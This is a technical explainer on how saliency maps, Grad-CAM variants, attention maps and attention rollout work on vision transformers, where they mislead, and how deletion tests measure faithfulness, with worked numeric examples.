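# Saliency maps and attention-based explanations for vision transformers, and how they fail

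## What does a vision transformer compute, and what is a heatmap meant to show?

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a grid of scores meant to show how much each region of an image mattered to a model's output. Software usually draws it as a color overlay on the image, so that a person can see whether the supposed evidence is, for example, the bird or the pond behind it. Engineers use heatmaps to look for faults in image models, and researchers publish them to argue that a model has learned something sensible.

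A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. At every layer it computes attention weights, which set how much information each patch passes to the others. Some heatmaps display these weights. Others use gradients or trace the output back through the layers. All of these methods can mislead. Some heatmaps barely change when a researcher replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, and some highlight patches of plain background.

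### From pixels to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer, ViT. Its Base model with 16-pixel patches, called ViT-B/16, cuts a color image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token, also of length 768 in this model. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each token, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Without it, the layers that follow would ignore the order of the patches.

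The model adds a [CLS] token to the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image. With it, 197 vectors enter the first of the model's 12 layers.

Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network, the MLP, works on each token separately. Both steps begin with layer normalization (LN), which rescales a token's vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. Both also add their result to the vector that was already there instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the 197 vectors that leave layer $\ell-1$, the next layer computes

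$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)).$$

After layer 12, the classifier takes only the [CLS] vector, normalizes it and multiplies it by a learned matrix. This produces one number per class, called a logit, or 1,000 logits for ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

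The patch tokens output by layer 12 have no effect on the class scores. Patches affect the scores only through the information that attention adds to [CLS], and this last happens in layer 12, where attention uses the patch tokens output by layer 11.

### Attention as a weighted average

ViT-B runs 12 attention heads side by side in each layer. Within a head, learned linear maps compute three vectors of length $d = 64$ from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

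$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. The paper's reasoning was that long vectors produce large dot products, which push the softmax into a range where gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$, so the head's output $o_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, multiplies the joined vector by another learned matrix and adds the product to token $i$.

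People draw the [CLS] token's attention as a heatmap because the token takes this average over patches, so the weights seem to show which patches it used information from. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this reading the patch integration assumption and dispute it for large models.

Attention weights can rank patches differently from the size of their contributions. Suppose the scaled scores between [CLS] and three patches are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first patch has a value vector of length 0.1 and the second has one of length 2, the first patch contributes a vector of length 0.07 and the second a vector of length 0.49. An attention map would still show the first patch as by far the brightest.

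The map also leaves out most of the computation. ViT-B produces 144 attention matrices per image, one for each of the 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and each matrix is 197 by 197. The usual attention map averages the [CLS] rows of the last layer's 12 matrices into 196 numbers.

### The models that recur

Research on heatmaps often uses the same few trained models. They share the architecture above, with small changes, and differ mainly in their training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the original ViT on as many as 303 million images with class labels. Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained DeiT, which has the same architecture, on ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million images (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020). Some versions of DeiT also learned to imitate a convolutional network, the older kind of image model that slides small filters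 across the picture.

CLIP combines an image encoder with a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a husky", one for each class, and the most similar sentence gives the class. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, on up to two billion image-caption pairs from the public LAION dataset.

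DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second task, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The researchers trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 142 million curated images, then distilled it into smaller models.

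How a vision transformer is trained determines which output a heatmap can explain. ViT and DeiT produce a logit for every class, so a heatmap can explain the logit for a chosen class. CLIP computes the similarity between an image and a sentence, so a heatmap explaining that similarity may change with the sentence. DINO and DINOv2 have no classes, so unless someone trains a classifier on top of them, a heatmap can only explain the [CLS] vector as a whole.

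### Marking the object, the evidence or the class

People want several things from a heatmap and often confuse them. One is localization, which means that the map highlights the object the label names. Researchers measure this by the map's overlap with boxes or outlines that people have drawn. Another is faithfulness, which means that the map marks what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires a map to identify every region with a substantial influence on the output and no other region. People also want the map to be class-specific, so that in a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the map for "dog" differs from the map for "cat".

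A map can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Caron and colleagues found that DINO's attention maps trace the outlines of objects, though the model was trained without outlines or labels. This shows that the maps can localize objects, but not whether the [CLS] vector depends on those regions. An attention map also cannot be class-specific, because no class is used to compute it.

In research on language, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out. For images, people tend to find a heatmap plausible when it highlights the object.

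A heatmap can accurately show what a classifier relies on and still look wrong to a person. In the classic example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Its 20 training photographs were chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. It therefore labels a husky in snow as a wolf. A faithful heatmap of that image marks the snow, not the animal, and looks like a broken explanation to someone who doesn't know how the classifier works. A heatmap that highlighted the husky's muzzle would be false, but it would make the classifier seem sensible and its mistake understandable.

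The same classifier has only two classes, so any evidence for "wolf" is equally strong evidence against "husky". A map that shows how strongly each region influences the output, but not in which direction, should therefore mark the snow for both classes. Identical maps are a warning sign only when the model should use different evidence for different classes, as with the dog and the cat.

This classifier was an artificial example, and its features came from a convolutional network. Vision transformers also rely on backgrounds, though researchers disagree about how much. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted animal photographs by background and found that a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder recognized 97.62 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.91 percent on grass. They kept the classes and backgrounds on which this same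 model did badly, which inflates its gap, but other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the same photographs.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that photographs with different backgrounds also differ in pose and scale. They report almost the same share of background-driven errors in the easy group of photographs (6.23 percent) as in the hard group (7.26 percent). However, they counted these errors using their own heatmap method, so the accuracy of the figures depends on how faithful that method is.

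Experiments that change the background and keep the animal are easier to interpret. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on the Waterbirds dataset, which places cut-out birds on land or sea backgrounds, and reports that it classified 88.3 percent of waterbirds correctly over water and 70.1 percent over land. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise only to a background region in photographs of loggerhead turtles. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for a ViT-B/32 and by 54 for CLIP with the same size of encoder. So a heatmap that highlights the water around a turtle may well be correct.

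### The deletion test

We therefore cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it, and we cannot observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers instead use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For images, the most common proxy is the deletion test. It removes patches from most to least important, as ranked by the heatmap, and records the class score after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the score curve, where smaller is better.

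An invented example shows the arithmetic. Divide the picture of the husky into four patches: snow on the left, snow on the right, the face and the body. The classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.90 when both snow patches are present, 0.80 when one is left and 0.10 when both are gone. The animal makes no difference. Three heatmaps rank the patches differently:

- The snow map ranks left snow, right snow, face, body.
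- The animal map ranks face, body, left snow, right snow.
- The mixed map ranks left snow, face, body, right snow.

The reverse test removes the least important patches first. The score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better.

| Heatmap | Scores, most important removed first | Area | Scores, least important removed first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
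| Snow map | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.775 |
| Animal map | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Mixed map | 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.725 |

The snow map does better than the animal map on both tests, as it should. The mixed map correctly puts a snow patch first, but the other snow patch keeps the score up until the end of the deletion test. The resulting area is above the average of 0.625 for removing patches in random order, so the mixed map does worse than chance on that test. It does better than chance on the reverse test because a single snow patch is enough to keep the answer at "wolf".

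Roughly, the deletion test measures how well the model works without the top-ranked patches, and the reverse test measures how well it works with only those patches. If the effects of the patches added up, the two areas would have the same sum for every heatmap and the second test would be redundant. The second test adds information when patches duplicate or depend on one another. This is common in photographs, where snow, for example, usually covers more than one patch.

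The related insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important parts first. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists it with deletion as a standard measure. If both tests use the same filler for missing patches, insertion produces the same images as deleting the least important patches first, but in the opposite order.

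In practice, researchers run these tests over whole datasets and in finer steps. Agarwal and colleagues enlarge a 14 by 14 heatmap to the image's size of 224 by 224 pixels, replace about 0.5 percent of the image's pixels with random noise at each of 100 steps, and track the model's accuracy instead of the score for one image.

There are also several ways to "remove" a patch, such as painting over its pixels or leaving them unchanged and blocking attention to its token. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends blocking attention for vision transformers. The choice of method can change the result. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined the husky photograph and found that snow segments painted over with their average color come out off-white and still look like snow.

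## How does Grad-CAM work, and what changes on a vision transformer?

Grad-CAM is a heatmap method for convolutional networks that many people now use on vision transformers. It combines the gradient of a class score with the network's internal activations. Several related methods instead use the gradient with respect to the input pixels, and their faults explain much of Grad-CAM's design.

### Gradients at the pixels

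The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated its use with a linear model. If the score is $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, then a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ it behaves approximately like a linear model with weights

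$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

One backward pass gives these weights for all pixels. A color pixel has three weights, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. $S_c$ is normally the logit rather than the softmax probability, because the probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall. Its gradient therefore mixes evidence for the chosen class with evidence against the others.

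A gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the linear model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradients are $w_1$ and $w_2$, but the prediction is the sum of the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$. Gradient times input therefore scores pixel $i$ by

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this product equals, up to a scaling factor and numerical details, a basic form of relevance propagation, which passes the score backward layer by layer. But a pixel whose value is zero always scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

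Both methods also fail where the score has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods assign $x$ zero importance, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

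Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image instead of one.

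Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A method from economics, which averages each input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The scores also depend on the baseline, and black pixels always score zero against a black one.

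SmoothGrad addresses a different fault. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy, so the map may look like static. As Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, define it, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $N$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

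Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, changes the backward pass itself. An earlier technique, the deconvnet, ran a network in reverse to reconstruct the image pattern that excites a chosen neuron. It produced no recognizable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, a common way of shrinking feature maps. Guided backpropagation gave much sharper pictures. If a ReLU had input $z$ on the forward pass and receives gradient $g$ on the backward pass, the two rules are

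$$\text{ordinary: } g\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0], \qquad \text{guided: } g\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[g>0].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An active ReLU that receives a gradient of −3 passes on −3 under the ordinary rule and 0 under the guided one. The result is no longer a true gradient, and it cannot show evidence against a class. The rule also does not apply directly to the standard ViT, which uses GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU.

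### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) compared heatmaps for the classes "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals. Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two classes. The paper's method marked the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog" by computing the map at a layer near the network's output instead of at the pixels.

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels. Each channel $A^k$ is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned filter responded at each position. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), works on networks that average each channel over its $Z$ positions and then multiply the averages by class weights $w_k^c$. Leaving out any constant term, the order of the sums can change:

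$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the exact contribution of position $(i,j)$ to the score, up to the constant factor $1/Z$. CAM draws these values as a heatmap.

Many networks do not end this way and have no such weights. Grad-CAM estimates them by averaging the gradient of the class logit over each channel:

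$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then multiplies every channel by its weight, adds the channels together and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM uses the ReLU to remove negative values, which probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the map sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

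Take a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and suppose their mean gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.0&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and the ReLU leaves a single positive cell of 1.0 at the top left. The second channel has the stronger activation, but its weight is negative, so its cell disappears.

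Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and usually rescales the values from 0 to 1. Rescaling hides how large the original scores were. The cell of 1.0 would look just as bright if every score had been 100 times smaller.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and retain spatial information. In VGG-16 this layer is only 14 by 14, so the map is coarse. For finer detail, they enlarged the map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, with the result of guided backpropagation. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, marks the cat and shows its stripes. However, the detail comes from guided backpropagation, and Draelos and Carin recall in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) that both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM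 can produce convincing maps for networks with random weights.

### What the averaging can hide

Draelos and Carin object to the averaging step in Grad-CAM. A channel may raise the score at one position and lower it at another, but Grad-CAM gives it a single weight for the whole image. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k ,$$

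where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. This is gradient times input, applied at an inner layer. A ReLU usually follows for display.

The 2 by 2 example shows how far the two methods can diverge. Many different gradients have means of 0.5 and −0.2. Suppose they are

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&-0.6\\-0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

HiResCAM then gives the top left cell −1 × 2 = −2 and the bottom right cell 1 × 3 = 3. After the ReLU, only the bottom right cell remains, while Grad-CAM highlights only the top left. If the class score is a weighted sum of these activations, HiResCAM is right, because the bottom right cell adds 3 to the score and the top left cell subtracts 2.

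Draelos and Carin's guarantee covers networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the gradients are the fully connected layer's weights, and HiResCAM displays the terms that add up to the score. The guarantee does not extend to earlier layers or to networks with a more complicated ending. In networks that average each channel before a single linear layer, including the common ResNet models, the gradient is the same at every position of a channel. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map at the last convolutional layer, so the objection to Grad-CAM does not apply there.

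### Putting the tokens back on their grid

A standard vision transformer has no convolutional channels after its first step, so people build a substitute from its tokens. In ViT-B/16, they take the 197 token vectors at a chosen point in the network, drop the one for [CLS] and arrange the other 196 in their original positions on the 14 by 14 grid. Each of the 768 entries in a token's vector serves as one channel, and the Grad-CAM formulas apply with $Z = 196$.

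A vision transformer has many points where Grad-CAM can be applied. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates in every block (transformer layer): the normalized input to attention, the attention weights, the outputs of the heads, the normalized input to the MLP, the MLP's output and the output of the whole block. The channel weights can come from the average gradient over the patch tokens or from the gradient at [CLS] alone. With 12 blocks, that makes 6 × 12 × 2 = 144 possible maps for one image and one class, before any choice about how to combine the heads.

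Wall and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like the negative of the expected map. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. An author who tries several versions can therefore pick the most convincing one, though a single photograph is not enough to tell which is most faithful.

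### Why the last block gives a blank map

The output of the last block is the wrong place to apply Grad-CAM if the classifier reads only [CLS], even though it seems to be the closest counterpart of the last convolutional layer. The patch tokens output by block 12 don't affect such a classifier's scores, so the gradient at each of them is exactly zero. All 768 channel weights are then zero, and the map is blank.

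The gradient at the patch tokens is also zero inside block 12 once attention has finished, including at the input to the MLP. The patch tokens last affect the score at the normalized input to attention, from which the block computes the keys and values that [CLS] uses. The standard ViT recipe in the open-source library pytorch-grad-cam targets this point, and Nishankar and colleagues followed that recipe.

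The gradient at [CLS] is not zero at the output of block 12, so using it to weight the channels of the patch tokens avoids a blank map. The map shows how closely each patch token matches a direction in which moving [CLS] would raise the class score. But the patch tokens at this layer had no influence on the score.

Some transformers avoid this difficulty because they classify by averaging their final patch tokens instead of using [CLS], so the last block's output does receive a gradient.

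### Why averaging suits tokens less well

A convolutional network computes each channel by applying the same small filter at every position. If the filter responds to dogs' ears, Grad-CAM can reasonably give that channel one positive weight for "dog" wherever an ear appears. The position of the response also indicates fairly well where the ear is, although deeper layers draw on larger areas of the image.

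A patch token is a weaker guide to position than a cell in a convolutional feature map. A token entering block 12 has passed through 11 rounds of attention, each of which could have added information from anywhere in the image. The token for a patch of pond may therefore carry information about a bird elsewhere in the image. Assigning the token's score to the pond assumes that the information stayed where it started. Wall and colleagues describe the normalized input to attention as free of relationships between patches, but this is strictly true only in the first block.

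Architecture can make the problem worse. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes less computation. On 20 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that its final features varied much less across positions than those of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56). The peak of the Grad-CAM map for EfficientViT was often away from the object.

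Averaging the gradients also discards information about attention. Consider one head in block 12 and hold its attention weights fixed. The gradient at the normalized patch token $x_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} = a_j W_V^\top g ,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight from [CLS] to patch $j$, $W_V$ is the matrix that turns tokens into values, and $g$ is the gradient at the head's output for [CLS]. Averaging over patches replaces every $a_j$ with the same mean.

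Suppose the value vectors of two patches support the class equally, but the [CLS] token attends to the first with a weight of 0.30 and to the second with a weight of 0.003. The first patch then contributes 100 times as much through this head. Grad-CAM scores the two equally, while HiResCAM preserves the 100 to 1 ratio. In a real model, the tokens also affect the attention weights and a nonlinear MLP follows, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold here either.

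The evidence for HiResCAM is less clear than the argument for it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that class-specific Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on both deletion and insertion in the breast-scan case study. This may be because Grad-CAM's averaging removes noise as well as information. Nishankar and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Grad-CAM is steadier than Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order derivatives.

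### What recent reviews recommend

Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default for vision transformers, except those with linear attention. In their benchmark, it took an average of 26.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 480 for integrated gradients. They base this recommendation largely on how well the maps localize objects, so it is weaker support for using Grad-CAM to find out what a model relied on.

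Their results also depended on the software. On ViT-B/16, they measured how much the Grad-CAM map changed when the image was altered slightly. The score was 1.94 with pytorch-grad-cam and 0.27 with their own minimal version (lower is more stable). They attribute the gap to the choice of implementation and target layer, though the second test also used fewer images.

Wall and colleagues recommend no particular layer, but they want authors to state which vectors they used and from which block, how they turned them into a grid, which score they differentiated (before or after the softmax), and what they averaged over. Few authors report these details. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformer-based vision models, 101 cited only versions designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that described one.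 Another 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, which provides code but no argument for why the method suits transformers.

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on activation maps. They argue that a faithful method for explaining a transformer has to follow relevance through attention and the residual connections, so swapping in a different feature map is not enough.

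## What do attention maps and attention rollout measure?

Attention maps avoid most of the choices that make Grad-CAM hard to adapt. The model computes attention weights between pairs of tokens on every forward pass, so making a map only requires arranging the [CLS] token's weights on the patch grid, without computing gradients. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to cover the whole network. Both methods show where attention could carry information, but not what information it carried or how the classifier used it.

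### Why attention maps look convincing

Much of the reputation of attention maps comes from DINO. Caron and colleagues drew the last layer's heads separately and found that different heads attended to different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. To test how well the maps matched objects, they made a mask from the brightest patches that together held 60 percent of a map's attention, and compared it with hand-drawn outlines for the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The score was the area shared by the mask and outline divided by the total area they covered. With the small ViT-S/16, DINO scored 45.9 percent, a model trained on labels 27.3 and a random baseline 22.0. These scores are for the best head, so the usual map, which averages the heads, may fit the objects less well.

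*Teaching Matters* (2022) extended the comparison to every layer and to more kinds of training. Three other methods that learn without labels (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) could match DINO. CLIP and a model trained on labels had much worse maps in the later layers. The gap was smaller in the early and middle layers, so a ragged last-layer map is weak evidence that a classifier ignores the object.

The same study also built masks from the attention of the patch tokens instead of [CLS]. In CLIP's final layer, these masks fit the objects far better than the [CLS] masks did. But CLIP's image vector comes from [CLS], so the patch tokens' attention weights in that layer cannot affect its output, even though they produce some of its best object masks.

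*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes even DINO's maps as too noisy to use directly for object discovery, because DINO trains [CLS] to match whole images rather than to locate objects in them.

### What the weights record

It is reasonable to look at attention because, as *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) notes, only attention moves information between tokens. If every route from a patch to [CLS] had a weight of zero, none of the patch's content could reach the class scores. But a large weight does not guarantee that the patch has much effect on those scores.

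Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, use a decomposition that makes the omissions visible. Adapted to a standard ViT and without constant terms, the attention step turns the vector $z_i$ of token $i$ into

$$z'_i = z_i + \sum_j \sum_h a^{h}_{ij}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_j),$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $W_V^h$ produces the value vectors and $W_O^h$ projects them back to full length. An attention map keeps only the $a^h_{ij}$. It drops the two matrices, which determine how large a contribution is and which way it points.

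For [CLS] in layer 12, the map also leaves out $z_i$, the vector that the residual connection carries forward. That vector contains what [CLS] gathered in the first 11 layers, so a patch that contributed in layer 6 can be dark on the last layer's map. The map doesn't show how the MLP then transforms the sum of $z_i$ and the attention output. By layer 12, $z_j$ contains information from other patches as well as patch $j$.

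Averaging the heads loses more information. *There is More to Attention* (2025) notes that heads with flat attention can dilute a strong one. Suppose one of 12 heads gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the other 11 spread their attention evenly over 197 tokens. The patch's average weight is about 0.055, so it still stands out, but the average doesn't show whether one head attended to it strongly or all 12 did so weakly.

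### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which addresses two of these omissions, the mixing between tokens in earlier layers and the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema worked on language models, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues soon used rollout in the original ViT paper.

Their starting point is a simplified layer that adds the attention average to the existing vectors, $V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + A_\ell V_\ell = (I + A_\ell)V_\ell$. Here $A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of a layer, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Dividing by two makes every row sum to one again:

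$$\hat A_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1 .$$

The heatmap is the [CLS] row of $R$, without the entry for [CLS] itself. Each entry is a sum over all routes from a patch at the input to [CLS] at the output, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Some versions leave out the factors of 1/2 and multiply the matrices $I + A_\ell$. This scales the whole map by a constant, so it looks the same after rescaling.

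*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplification of the model that keeps only the attention and the residual connections. Rollout is exact for this simplified model, but its accuracy for the real model depends on how similar the two are.

Attention flow treats the same attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between [CLS] in the top layer and each input token. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the route's weight is the minimum of the weights along it, instead of their product as in attention rollout.

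Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts from the start of a sentence whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain was much smaller for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on a sentiment task, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

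Flow also requires a lot of computation. For $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that computation grows as $L n^2$ for rollout and $L^2 n^4$ for flow. Halving the patch size of a ViT from 16 to 8 pixels raises the number of tokens from 197 to 785. By these formulas, rollout would need about 16 times as much computation and flow about 250 times as much. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) leaves flow out of its experiments on images because of the computation it requires.

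### A two-layer example

Take a model with two layers, one head and three tokens: [CLS] and the patches p1 and p2. In layer 1, [CLS] and p2 attend only to themselves, while p1 gives itself a weight of 0.2 and p2 a weight of 0.8. In layer 2, [CLS] attends only to p1. (A real softmax never produces an exact zero, but zeros keep the arithmetic short.) With the tokens in the order [CLS], p1, p2, the layer 1 matrix and its mixture with the identity are

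$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.2&0.8\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.6&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The [CLS] row of layer 2 is (0, 1, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) after mixing. Rollout multiplies this row by $\hat A_1$:

$$0.5\,(1,0,0)+0.5\,(0,0.6,0.4)=(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2).$$

| Method | [CLS] | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
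| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Raw attention gives all the credit to p1. Rollout gives some to p2, because the p1 token already contained information from p2 when [CLS] attended to it. Flow gives the two patches closer scores, because the connection from [CLS] to p1 limits p1's score to 0.5 and the connection from p1 to p2 limits p2's score to 0.4.

The ranking depends on the half-and-half mix. If attention counted for a share $\lambda$ of layer 1 instead of 0.5, p2's part of the patch credit would be $0.8\lambda$, and p2 would overtake p1 when $\lambda$ exceeded 0.625. In a real network, the balance depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors, and it can differ between layers, tokens and images. Ferrando and colleagues call the assumption of equal influence a drawback of rollout.

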